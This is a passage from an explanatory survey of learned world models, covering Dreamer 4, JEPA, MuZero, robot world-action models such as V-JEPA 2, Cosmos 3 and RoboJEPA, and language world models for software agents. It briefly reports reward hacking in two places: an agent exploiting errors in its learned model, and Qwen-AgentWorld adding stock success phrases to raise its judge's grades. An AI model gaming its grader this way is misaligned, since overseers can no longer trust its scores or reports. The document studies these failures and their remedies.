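Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft without any live practice. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, which included video and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. One network compresses the frames. A transformer, the type of network used in most language models, predicts the next compressed frame by starting from random noise and cleaning it up in four passes. After learning to predict the recordings, the system learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, it improved its policy on play generated by the world model, which stayed fixed.

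In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 per cent of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29 per cent of the time and found diamonds 0.7 per cent of the time. An imitation agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made an iron pickaxe 11 per cent of the time. Dreamer 4's diamond rate is not directly comparable with DreamerV3's, because DreamerV3 had half-hour episodes, used simplified crafting commands and practised in the game, whereas Dreamer 4 used raw mouse and keyboard actions and learned from human recordings.

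Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model they tested. After the player placed a few blocks, that earlier model tended to generate large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason.

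Later work has mostly altered parts of the design. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with TWISTER, which replaces DreamerV3's recurrent memory with a transformer, and R2I, which replaces it with a state-space model. Wong (2026), in *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models*, notes that Dreamer follows a single sampled state when predicting the future, and proposes tracking many at once so that incompatible possibilities stay separate. Hafner and Yan have since left Google DeepMind to found Embo, which is building world models for humanoid robots, according to Faisal (2026), in *Ex-DeepMind Duo's Robot-Brain Startup Embo Raises $110 Million Seed*.

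### Predicting features instead of pixels

If leaves are moving outside the window, a model that has to reconstruct the camera image is penalised for every leaf it gets wrong. Yann LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, avoids this by comparing predictions with an encoding of the next observation. With φ for the encoder and p for the predictor, a typical objective for a model that takes actions into account is

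‖ p(φ(oₜ), aₜ) − φ(oₜ₊₁) ‖² + a penalty against collapse

The encoder does not have to reproduce the leaves, so it can leave them out. But if it leaves out everything, so that φ gives the same output for every image, the prediction error is zero and the model is useless. The second term prevents this failure, which is called representation collapse. Zhu cites LeWorldModel, which pushes the encodings towards a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction. An encoder with a constant output cannot produce such a distribution.

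Even when training prevents total collapse, the encoder can still lose important details. The slight slip before a mug drops is harder to predict than the position of the shelf, so the encoder may keep only the shelf's position. Joint-embedding models suit cases with plenty of video and a lot of irrelevant detail. The agent can plan with them by encoding a picture of the goal and searching for actions whose predicted outcome has a similar encoding, as V-JEPA 2 does on robot arms. People can inspect the predictions as images only if someone trains a separate decoder.

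### Predicting only what planning needs

In 2019, Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind introduced MuZero, which encodes the current observation and updates the encoding for each imagined action. At each step, it predicts the reward, the total reward to follow, and which actions a longer search would favour. A tree search uses these predictions to explore promising sequences of actions before choosing the next one. The training objective doesn't require the encoding to resemble the board or the screen, so the encoding can leave out details that don't help with the predictions.

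Zhu calls a representation control-sufficient if an agent using it can do as well as one that remembers the full history. MuZero is designed to learn such a representation for a game with one fixed reward. But a representation that is sufficient for one reward may not be sufficient for another. If the arm gets the same reward for shelving any mug, its model need not represent colour, and without colour the arm can't pick out the blue mug when someone asks for it.

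A model trained without reconstruction also has less to learn from, because rewards can be rare while every frame provides something to reconstruct. Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on 14 tasks and found that its performance depended mostly on the reconstruction objective and less on predicting rewards and values. That favours predicting observations when rewards are sparse, but the result comes from an agent designed around reconstruction. MuZero's approach makes most sense when the reward is fixed and practice is easy to get, as in board games.

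### Gathering experience

A world model can learn only from what the agent has encountered. Random actions are enough for Pierce and Kuipers's robot to discover its treads, but they rarely produce a long sequence of correct moves. In a test called Deep Sea, the agent must choose the correct one of two moves at every step. Random choices would complete a 20-step version about once in a million attempts. DreamerV3, which explores mainly through a bonus for keeping its actions varied, scored 0 on Deep Sea. Bootstrapped DQN, which keeps several estimates of each action's value and follows one at a time, scored a perfect 1.

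Another method is to reward the agent for being surprised. After each action, it receives a bonus equal to its prediction error:

bonus = ‖ ôₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁ ‖²

This sends the agent towards things it has not yet learned to predict. As it learns about them, the bonus shrinks and the agent moves on.

The method fails when something can never be predicted. Suppose the command-line program finds a command that prints 0 or 1 at random. The best prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time, however long the program practises. Listing a new folder might give an error of 0.4 at first and 0.01 after a few tries. Eventually the random command earns the largest bonus, and the program runs it forever. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because a robot that seeks surprise could get stuck in front of a television showing static.

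One solution is to reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for prediction error. It then gets no reward for the random digits, but it also gets none for a subject so difficult that progress takes a long time to appear. Another solution is to train several models on different samples of the agent's experience and reward actions for which their predictions differ. The predictions differ for a folder that was in none of the samples, but all the models learn to predict 0.5 for the random digits, so the bonus disappears.

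### Why watching is not enough

The agent can also learn from recordings of others, but these may mislead it about cause and effect. Suppose the program studies the logs of 100 nightly backups. On 50 nights the disk was nearly full, and the backup had an 80 per cent chance of failing. On the other 50 nights the chance was 20 per cent. The logs do not record how full the disk was, but the human operators could see it. They restarted the backup service on 40 of the nights when the disk was nearly full and on 10 of the others, but restarting had no effect on whether the backup failed.

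The expected failure rate after a restart is (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2) / 50, or 68 per cent. Without a restart it is (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.2) / 50, or 32 per cent. A model that predicts the logs perfectly will therefore predict that restarting more than doubles the risk. If the program decides by coin toss whether to restart, nights with and without a restart will have the same mix of full and empty disks on average, and both will have a failure rate of about 50 per cent.

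The coin toss works because it makes the choice independent of the hidden cause. An agent's choices do not need to be random if the model accounts for everything the agent used to make them. An agent has a record of its own inputs, but usually not of everything a human operator saw. If the logs had recorded the free disk space, the program could have compared cases with similar amounts of it and learned the action's true effect from the logs alone.

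Zhu notes that a model trained on video without recorded actions averages over whatever people happened to do, which limits its use for planning. One remedy is an inverse dynamics model, which learns from a smaller labelled set to infer the action that connects two successive frames, and can then label the rest. But different actions can produce the same change, so it may not be possible to recover a single action.

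To test how many action labels a model needs, Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4 on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the actions for only part of that video. With 100 hours of actions, the model kept 85 per cent of the improvement that came from having all the labels on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. In a separate experiment, they provided actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscape and tested the model in two other regions, which it had seen only in unlabelled video. It kept 76 and 80 per cent of the improvement there. So the model could learn most of what it knew by watching, and a modest amount of action data connected that knowledge to the controls.

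Dreamer 4 gives its policy a description of the task but withholds it from the part of the network that predicts the next frame. Otherwise the model might wrongly learn that being asked for a diamond makes diamonds appear, since players who were looking for diamonds ended up with them more often.

### How errors compound

Even a model that has learned the right causes makes small mistakes, which add up over a long prediction. The earlier figure of 36 per cent of 50-step runs being right, at 98 per cent accuracy per step, is 0.98⁵⁰ and assumes that errors are independent. By the same calculation, 74 per cent of runs are still right after 15 steps and about 50 per cent after 34. For 90 per cent of 50-step runs to be right, the error rate per step would have to fall from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

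Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose the model never errs in half of all runs, and in the other half is right 96 per cent of the time at each step. Its average accuracy is still 98 per cent, but 56 per cent of 50-step runs are now free of errors. Assuming independence can also be too optimistic, because a mistaken prediction becomes the next input, and another error is more likely if that input is unlike anything in the training data.

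For continuous quantities, how errors accumulate also depends on the physics. Suppose a model of the arm adds one millimetre of error at each step. If the motion shrinks existing errors by a tenth at each step, as when a mug settles into a groove, the total error levels off at about one centimetre. If the motion magnifies them by a tenth, as when a tall stack begins to topple, the total is more than a metre after 50 steps.

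Designers can reduce the damage by training or running the model to allow for imperfect inputs. When Dreamer 4 generates new frames, it adds a little noise to the earlier ones so that their small flaws matter less. A planner can also carry out only the first action of its plan, observe the result and plan again. This method, called model predictive control, prevents prediction errors from accumulating from one executed action to the next, though each new plan still depends on an imperfect forecast.

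### When a planner exploits its model

Planning makes model errors worse in another way, because a planner picks the action with the best predicted result, and an error can make a bad action look excellent. Suppose a model has an independent one in ten chance of greatly overrating each plan, and otherwise predicts correctly. If the planner considers 50 equally good plans, the probability that at least one is overrated is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or more than 99 per cent. The planner will then choose an overrated plan, so the model is wrong about almost every plan the agent carries out, even though it is right about 90 per cent of all plans.

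Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in a game where the player dodges fireballs. Inside the learned model, their agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting, but it did not work in the real game. The researchers made the model's predictions more random, which made its flaws harder to exploit. The typical sign of exploitation is a growing gap between predicted and actual reward. Judged by predicted reward alone, the agent would seem to be improving.

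Short imagined runs help because they leave less room to reach situations where the model is wrong. They need to start from recorded situations, as DreamerV3's 15-step runs do, and errors in the critic can still mislead the policy about what happens after the run ends. Another remedy is to train an ensemble of models and subtract their disagreement from the predicted reward. If three models value a plan at 18, 4 and 11, it should rank below a plan that all three value at 10, even though its average of 11 is higher. An agent that is exploring seeks out this same disagreement, so it has to keep track of whether it is currently trying to learn or to succeed. Ensembles also miss errors that all their models share, and shared errors are likely if the models have the same design and similar data.

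The most direct remedy is to collect more data. In the three-state example, a lucky run of quick placements would lead the arm to place quickly more often, and the extra counts would correct the estimate. After an unlucky run, the arm would stop placing quickly, so the estimate would remain uncorrected. Some exploration is therefore necessary even after the plan seems settled.

Dreamer 4 could not collect fresh data, so Hafner and colleagues limited exploitation by other means. Half of its training examples came from stretches of play in which the player completed one of the tasks. They excluded these examples from the world model's training in the later phases, since a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often. They also penalised the policy for moving far from the behaviour it had copied from human players. The penalty keeps the agent in situations that the recordings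 cover, but it also discourages strategies that no player tried, even if they would work.

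## World models for robots, learned from video and robot data

Dreamer 4 learned from recordings that paired video with the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Few recordings of the physical world include the actions. The internet has a vast amount of video of people picking up mugs, but it doesn't record how hard their fingers pressed, and human hands differ from robot grippers. Robot recordings do include actions, but they are scarce because someone usually has to steer a real robot arm to produce them. Meta's V-JEPA 2, for example, learned from more than a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of robot data.

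### Ways to combine video with actions

The simplest method is to train on video first and add actions later. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives the example of GR-2, whose developers trained it first on internet video, then on robot recordings to predict both video and actions. Dreamer 4's results with partly labelled video suggest that a modest amount of robot data may be enough for the second stage.

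An inverse dynamics model, which infers the action between two frames, can label old video and can also control a robot directly. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes one design in which a video model generates pictures of the task being done, and an inverse dynamics model then works out the movements between them. This fails if the generated video shows something impossible, such as a mug jumping into the gripper between two frames, because no movement of the arm will reproduce it.

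Unlike an inverse dynamics model, a latent action model can start without labelled examples. One network compares two successive frames and produces a short code, and another predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. The code must be short, or it could contain the whole later frame. Clips in which a hand moves left should then get similar codes, and a small amount of robot data can link the codes to motor commands. However, the code describes whatever changed, including a shaking camera or a person walking past. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), some developers derive the codes from optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image.

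The remaining method is to train one model to predict future video and actions together, which makes it a world-action model. Zhu explains the logic in terms of a joint probability distribution. Suppose 100 recordings begin with a gripper beside a mug:

| | Mug moves | Mug stays |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper pushes | 45 | 15 |
| Gripper waits | 0 | 40 |

The gripper pushes in 60 of the 100 recordings, so a policy that copies them pushes 60 per cent of the time. A world model predicts that a push moves the mug 75 per cent of the time, because the mug moved in 45 of those 60 recordings. An inverse dynamics model estimates a 27 per cent chance that the gripper pushed if the mug stayed where it was, because the gripper pushed in 15 of the 55 recordings where the mug stayed. All three percentages come from the same table. Video without action labels gives only the column totals, so a model trained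 on it alone would predict that the mug moves 45 per cent of the time, whatever the gripper does.

Earlier robot systems usually trained the world model separately and gave its latent state to a small policy network. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* points out that the world model's prediction errors therefore never changed the policy's parameters. In a joint model, training on these errors also updates the policy.

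### V-JEPA 2

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a model in two stages. In the first stage, they hid patches of 22 million video clips and images and trained the model to predict the encodings of the hidden patches instead of the pixels. With a small extra network added, the model could predict from a video of someone cooking what that person would do one second later. The right action was among its top five predictions 39.7 per cent of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6 per cent for the best earlier system. But after this stage the model could not yet predict the effect of moving a gripper five centimetres to the left.

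For the second stage, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on DROID, a public collection of recordings of people operating a Franka robot arm. They used four-second clips at four frames per second. Seven numbers describe the gripper in each frame: three for its position, three for its orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in these numbers from one frame to the next. The clips needed no labels for task or success, so failed attempts were useful too.

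To give the robot a task, someone shows it a picture of the desired result. The robot then looks for the action a that minimises

‖ p(zₜ, bₜ, a) − z_goal ‖₁

where z is the encoding of the current camera image, b is the gripper's seven numbers, p is the predictor and z_goal is the encoding of the picture. The subscript 1 means that the distance is the sum of the absolute differences.

The planner searches by repeated sampling, using the cross-entropy method. Suppose the gripper should move 6 centimetres to the right, and the first random candidates are moves of −5, 1, 4 and 7 centimetres. If the model is correct, it predicts that these would leave the gripper 11, 5, 2 and 1 centimetres from the goal. The planner keeps the best two, 4 and 7, and samples new candidates around their average of 5.5, with a smaller spread. V-JEPA 2-AC used 800 candidates and ten rounds for each action, and the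 robot replanned after every action.

In these tests the planner looked only one step ahead, so it could not plan to lower the gripper to the cup before carrying the cup away. For pick-and-place, Assran and colleagues therefore gave it two intermediate pictures, one of the gripper holding the object and one of the object near its destination.

They tested the model on Franka arms in two labs that do not appear in DROID, with ten trials per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, a policy that they had fine-tuned on the whole of DROID and that also accepts a goal picture. These are the average success rates:

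| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Meta's own researchers ran this comparison, with only 20 trials per figure. Pick-and-place succeeded more often than grasping alone, even though it includes a grasp, so the details of the set-up evidently matter a great deal. Still, the gap on cups is too large to be chance, and V-JEPA 2-AC achieved it with just 62 hours of robot data.

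### More robot data

Meta's later model takes one picture of the final result and no intermediate ones. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained it on 6,692 hours of robot activity from 12 kinds of robot, about a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had. They used a newer encoder, V-JEPA 2.1, which they kept fixed, and varied the predictor from 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

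Prediction error fell smoothly as training computation increased. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the larger models' errors, which were around 0.2, to within about 0.001. In simulation, abilities appeared in a fairly clear order. Models could move the arm to a target after about 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training, do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰, and go around an obstacle after 10²¹ to 10²².

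The last ability to appear was pushing an object towards a target. In that test, the arm started and ended in the same position, so the goal picture differed from the current view only in the object's position. No model trained with fewer than about 10²² operations succeeded.

More computation alone will probably not reduce the errors much further, because the fitted curve levels off just below those that the largest models already reach. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more varied robot data rather than more parameters. Robot data still seems to limit progress, even with a hundred times as much of it.

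### Cosmos 3, a world-action model

NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* technical report (June 2026) describes a family of models that handle text, images, video, sound and actions in one network. Nano, the version NVIDIA turned into a robot policy, has 16 billion parameters, and a larger version, Super, has 64 billion. One part of the network interprets the instruction and images, and the other generates video, sound and actions from random noise, as Dreamer 4 does with frames.

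In the sequence that the model processes, each action sits between the frame before it and the frame after it. The same network can therefore do three jobs, depending on which parts of the sequence start as noise:

| Mode | The model receives | The model generates |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Current frames and the coming actions | Future frames |
| Inverse dynamics model | A complete video | The actions between its frames |
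| Policy | Current frames and an instruction | Actions and future frames |

These are the three calculations from the mug table, with a neural network in place of the counts.

Different robots have different controls, so NVIDIA describes actions by what moved rather than by motor signals. Three numbers describe the gripper's change in position between frames, six describe its rotation, and one describes how far open it is. For video from a head-mounted camera, the actions are the movements of the wearer's head, wrists and fingertips. Recordings of people can therefore provide actions too, as long as someone has tracked their hands. Each kind of body has its own small input and output layers, and all of them share the rest of the network.

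NVIDIA fine-tuned Nano on DROID to make a robot policy. In NVIDIA's own comparison, the policy scored 39.7, against 28.1 for π0.5, a widely used policy from Physical Intelligence that does not generate video. At predicting the results of a robot's actions, Super scored only slightly higher than Nano (26.0 against 25.5), despite being four times larger. Ctrl-World, a specialised robot world model, scored 23.0.

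RoboArena, which ranks policies from different developers, is the closest thing to an outside check. According to the NVIDIA report, the Cosmos 3 policy ranked first at the time of writing.

### Praxis-1

Runway, a company known for video generators, released its world-action model Praxis-1 in November 2026. The model has 27 billion parameters and predicts video and actions together. These figures come from Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Robot Report, and rest on Runway's own claims.

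On the RoboLab-120 benchmark, Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2 per cent of 1,200 episodes, compared with 42.9 per cent for FLUX 3 Action, 36.8 for Cosmos 3 Nano and 28.0 for π0.5. If every model ran 1,200 independent episodes, the standard error of the difference between two of these scores is about two percentage points, so luck could explain the lead over FLUX 3 Action but not the lead over the other two. The score for π0.5 is almost the same as in NVIDIA's table, which suggests that Runway and NVIDIA used the same benchmark. If so, Cosmos 3 scored about three points lower in Runway's figures than in NVIDIA's.

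Praxis-1 ranked fifth on the full leaderboard. Runway's claim to first place applies only to world-action models and to open-source policies that go directly from images to actions.

Trials with robot makers give some idea of how well this carries over to real work. Noble Machines, which builds humanoid robots, fine-tuned Praxis-1 on half an hour of examples of picking up wooden planks one at a time and putting them in a container. The model then succeeded in all 15 attempts, and in 6 out of 10 with a disordered pile of planks it had not seen before.

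Runway also claims that ordinary web video is as useful for pretraining as video of people operating robots. If true, this would largely solve the data shortage, but it doesn't fit easily with the RoboJEPA results, where a lack of robot data seemed to limit progress. Both findings could be true, because RoboJEPA kept its video-trained encoder fixed and measured only what robot data added.

### Policies that do not predict the future

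The main alternative is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes images and an instruction and outputs actions. Octo and π0.5 are both VLAs. They learn mostly by copying demonstrations. People can tell them what to do in words, and they respond quickly because they don't search through possible actions, but they can't compare an action with its alternatives.

Zholus and colleagues ran RoboJEPA and two VLAs on the same tasks with a real Franka arm:

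| Successful attempts | RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| Lift an object | 50% | 12% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 40% | 53% |

The VLAs did best on the hardest task and worst on the easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because the word "lift" is rare in DROID, which mostly shows objects being picked up and placed. They warn against treating the table as a direct comparison, since the VLAs received written instructions while RoboJEPA received a picture of the exact result. The table still shows that a VLA needs demonstrations of something close to the requested task, whereas a planner needs a model that stays accurate long enough to reach the goal.

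*VLA-JEPA* (2026) combines the two approaches by adding a latent world model to a VLA. On a banana-picking task with ten trials per system, it did no better than π0.5, and both succeeded about half the time. After a failed grasp, π0 and π0.5 kept the gripper closed, because their demonstrations never showed anyone opening it and trying again. VLA-JEPA could regrasp, which *VLA-JEPA* attributes to its training on human videos, where people often try again. The paper argues that regrasping requires only knowing when to do it, not new knowledge of physics. If so, the videos improved the policy but not the world model.

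Cosmos 3 and Praxis-1 differ from π0.5 in their training data and design as well as in whether they generate video, so it is hard to tell how much predicting the future contributes in any of these comparisons. A fairer test would be to train the same network on the same data with and without the video objective.

### How the predictions fail

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* reports that leading video generators model physics poorly, and that how realistic their video looks is unrelated to how well they model it. Benchmarks such as Physics-IQ test physical accuracy separately. IT-Online reports NVIDIA's launch claim that Cosmos 3 ranks first among open models on Physics-IQ, but it gives no score, so the model could still get much of the physics wrong.

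Robot tests give a more practical measure. Assran and colleagues fine-tuned an early Cosmos video model on DROID and used it for planning. The arm reached its target position in 80 per cent of trials, but it grasped the box in only 20 per cent and never grasped the cup. Some of these failures may be due to a smaller search, because the video model was so slow that they tested only 80 candidate plans per round instead of 800.

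Runway reports a correlation of 0.95 between how well policies do in its world model and how well they do on real robots. Le Fil Robotique notes that the company published no details of the method. A simulation can also be inaccurate even if the correlation is perfect. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time in reality and 60, 70 and 80 per cent in the simulation, the correlation is 1. The simulation would be useful for choosing the best policy, but it would overestimate their success rates by 20 to 40 percentage points.

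Objects in a model's predictions can also change while they are out of view. RoboJEPA predicts with direct access to only the last eight steps, so a mug that stays behind a box for longer may reappear in a different place or not at all. A second camera helps if it can still see the mug, and larger versions of RoboJEPA are better at keeping two camera views consistent. None of the robot results above measures this failure. The nearest figure is Dreamer 4's 9.6-second memory in Minecraft.

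Models also respond poorly to actions that are rare in their training data. Assran and colleagues limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in DROID. Even within that range, the model's response could be too weak or too strong. In one reaching test, the correct movement was 10 centimetres, but the model gave its best rating to a movement of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. Replanning after every step makes up for much of these errors, and the gripper ended within 4 centimetres of its target in all three reaching tests. The model also had trouble predicting which way an action would move the arm when the robot's base was out of view, so the researchers tried several camera positions by hand until they found one that worked.

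V-JEPA 2-AC receives no information about touch or force. A full mug with a lid looks the same as an empty one, so the model cannot tell from a picture how firmly to grip it. Defining actions by what moved makes this worse, because if the arm pulls hard on a stuck drawer and nothing moves, the recorded action is zero, the same as if the arm had not pulled. Cosmos 3 describes robot arm movements in the same way. It is not clear how many failed grasps the lack of touch and force data explains, because none of these comparisons adds or removes a touch sensor.

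Finally, prediction can be too slow for control. V-JEPA 2-AC needed 16 seconds to choose each action on a single graphics processor, and the early Cosmos model needed four minutes. At those speeds, planning a pick-and-place attempt of 18 actions would take about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos. RoboJEPA plans several steps ahead in a few seconds, but it needs several processors. World-action models generate an action directly instead of searching for one, and NVIDIA says that Cosmos 3 Nano can do this in a fraction of a second. The World Tokens model learns to predict video and actions together, then runs on the robot with the video part removed. It therefore benefits from prediction during training but doesn't have to generate video while it works.

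## World models for agents that work in software

Data is easier to collect in software than on robots. A program at a command line can record every action it takes and every result it gets, and its owners can run it on as many machines as they can afford. In the early 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether they could learn much about intelligence from such a program.

### Whether intelligence needs a body

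Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, built mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. As Brooks explained in *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), the robots had no central model of the world. Many processes ran in parallel, each connected directly to sensing and acting. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks named situatedness and embodiment as the cornerstones of this approach. A situated system responds to the world as it is at that moment, and an embodied one has a body through which the world affects it. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, he gave an airline reservation system as an example of a system that is situated but not embodied, because it deals with the world only by exchanging messages.

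Brooks accepted some kinds of internal model. A later historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his clarification that a robot can have "partial models of the world".

In *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni (1993) of the University of Washington replied that researchers could study complete agents in real environments without building robots. He proposed operating systems and databases as environments, and argued that experiments there need less money, effort and expertise than experiments with robots. He called his agents softbots, short for software robots. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes the Internet Softbot, which acted through file transfer, remote login, email and file commands. Its sensors were archie, gopher and netfind, early services for finding things on the internet.

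Etzioni was right that an operating system is a real environment, since a deleted file is really gone. But he also thought software had the advantage of avoiding the "thorny but peripheral" problems of physical environments, whereas Brooks thought perception and movement were the foundation of intelligence. So they disagreed mostly about which problems were worth solving first, and building a softbot could not settle that disagreement.

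### What is different about software

Actions in software are discrete. A robot arm that moves 9.5 centimetres instead of 10 ends up nearly where it should be, but a command with one wrong letter may refer to a different file or to one that doesn't exist.

Software can also be copied exactly. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran their agents on a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose complete state can be saved and restored. They could try an action, look at the result and return to the moment before, whereas physical actions cannot be undone this precisely. The trial runs and the live run differed in under 1 per cent of the states they compared, mostly because colours or advertisements on web pages had changed.

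The hidden state is large, though. A disk may hold hundreds of thousands of files while the screen shows a few dozen lines of text. Much of the relevant state may be on other machines that the agent can't copy, and restoring a snapshot can't undo effects outside the machine, such as a sent email.

Other users also change the environment. If a colleague renames a folder between two of the program's commands, the program learns of it only when a command fails. Unless the model includes those users, their actions look like randomness in the transition function.

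### Predicting the next screen of text

A language world model predicts what an environment will print after an action. With c for a written description of the environment, it estimates

p_θ(oₜ₊₁ | c, hₜ, aₜ)

where the observation oₜ₊₁ is a piece of text that the model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Good predictions of the text do not guarantee that the model has kept track of the state. Suppose a folder contains two files and the program enters four commands:

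| Command | What the terminal prints | Files in the folder afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `ls` (list the files) | notes.txt report.txt | notes.txt, report.txt |
| `rm report.txt` (delete the report) | Nothing | notes.txt |
| `echo done` | done | notes.txt |
| `cat report.txt` (show the report) | An error: no such file | notes.txt |

A model that ignores the deletion can predict the first three results correctly and score 75 per cent, but at the fourth command it will make up the contents of report.txt. The only list of files in the history still includes report.txt, so the model has to work out from the `rm` command that the file is gone.

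Here the history at least contains the answer. If the program had run a clean-up script whose contents never appeared on screen, the history would not show which files had survived. The model's prediction would then be a guess, and a simulator would have to store that guess to keep later results consistent with it.

One remedy is to put the hidden state into the text that the model learns to predict. Meta trained its Code World Model, released in 2025, partly on records that list the values of a Python program's variables after each line runs. This is possible because a Python interpreter can report those values, but a company's server doesn't provide a complete list of its state.

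### Qwen-AgentWorld

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team used one model to simulate seven domains: command-line terminals, software engineering, web search, tool calls, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. For phones, browsers and desktops, the model predicts a text description of the buttons and other elements on the screen instead of pixels. It comes in two versions, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

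The description c can include the starting state, such as the installed packages and free disk space, along with instructions for the simulation. In one example, the instructions specify a machine with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, so that installing a large package fails halfway through. (The model can therefore print convincing details of a computer that does not exist.)

In the first of three training stages, the model learned to predict recorded results and general texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. Many tool calls just echo their input, so the Qwen team trained the model to predict only 5 per cent of this repeated text and kept the rest as context.

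The second stage taught the model to reason before predicting. Another model wrote three attempts for each of 10,250 situations. A judge picked the best of each three, and the team kept the 7,094 picks that were good enough.

The final stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 situations. A language model graded each prediction, and programs that checked exact correctness contributed a tenth of the reward. At one point the model learned to raise its grades by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions. The exact checks made this less effective, as did a rule that output with only one correct form had to match the real output.

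To test the model, the team built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 moments in real runs by other agents. GPT-5.2 graded each prediction against the real result for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. Computed results had to match exactly, while process numbers only had to look plausible. On a scale from 0 to 100, world-model training raised the smaller version's score from 47.7 to 56.4 and the larger version's from 54.7 to 58.7. GPT-5.4, the best general model in the comparison, scored 58.3.

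The lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, especially since Qwen-AgentWorld's training reward used the same five criteria as the test. Its improvement over its starting point is more informative. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal data alone raised the terminal score from 32.8 to 47.0, the software engineering score from 52.0 to 63.5, and the search score from 20.2 to 32.0. Some of what the model learned therefore applies across domains, although better reasoning or learning what the judge rewards could explain part of the gains in the other two domains.

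Search was the hardest domain, with a best score of 37.8, because no model can reliably predict what a changing web will return. The test supplies the real history before every prediction, so it doesn't measure whether a simulation stays accurate when the model has to continue from its own earlier output.

### Keeping the state outside the model

Agentic language world models, which appeared in October 2026, address that problem by giving the simulator its own memory. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace2Env, a system for cases where recordings of an environment exist but the environment is unavailable. A language model first turns the recordings into a "worldbook", which contains the possible actions, the kinds of facts to track, rules that seem to hold and examples of real results. The language model needs no further training.

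During a simulation, a language model acts as the environment. It can consult the worldbook, a record of what is currently true, and a log of earlier steps. When the agent enters `rm report.txt`, the simulator proposes an empty output and a change to the record saying that the file no longer exists. Another program checks the change against the rules and saves it. When the agent later enters `cat report.txt`, the simulator finds the entry and returns an error. If the record has no entry for a file, the simulator treats the file's existence as unknown rather than assuming the file is absent.

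Long and colleagues first tested single predictions in seven environments, four of them from AgentWorldBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the simulator, plain prompting scored 69.5 on average and the full system scored 75.9. Adding only the worldbook to the prompt raised the score to 74.4, while using the memory and checking without the worldbook raised it to just 70.8. The smaller gain is unsurprising because these tests supply the true history, so the simulator has little need for a memory.

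In these newer results, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with plain prompting scored 60.7 on the terminal part of the benchmark, above the larger Qwen-AgentWorld's 57.7. On software engineering it scored 63.5, below the larger Qwen-AgentWorld's 68.5. So general models have caught up in some areas without special training.

The more demanding test used the text games ALFWorld, which involves household chores, and SciWorld, which is set in a science laboratory. An agent did each task in the simulated game, and the researchers then replayed its actions in the real one.

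| | Success in the real game | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, plain prompting | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld, Trace2Env | 93% | 88% | 85% |
| SciWorld, plain prompting | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| SciWorld, Trace2Env | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

When the simulator relied on plain prompting, the agent did better in the simulation than in the real game, and almost nothing it did in simulated ALFWorld worked in the real one. This resembles model exploitation, although the agent was not searching for errors. In one case, the agent tried to "put" a tissue box somewhere, but the real game ignores that command and requires "move". The prompted simulator accepted "put" and kept its later responses consistent with the false result. Trace2Env correctly predicted that nothing would happen, and the agent found the right command.

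It's hard to say how much of this improvement comes from remembering the state, because the comparison does not include a simulator with the worldbook but without the stored record. The recordings also reveal facts about the game's commands, such as that it expects "move", and a few such facts could determine the outcome of many runs.

### Rules written as code

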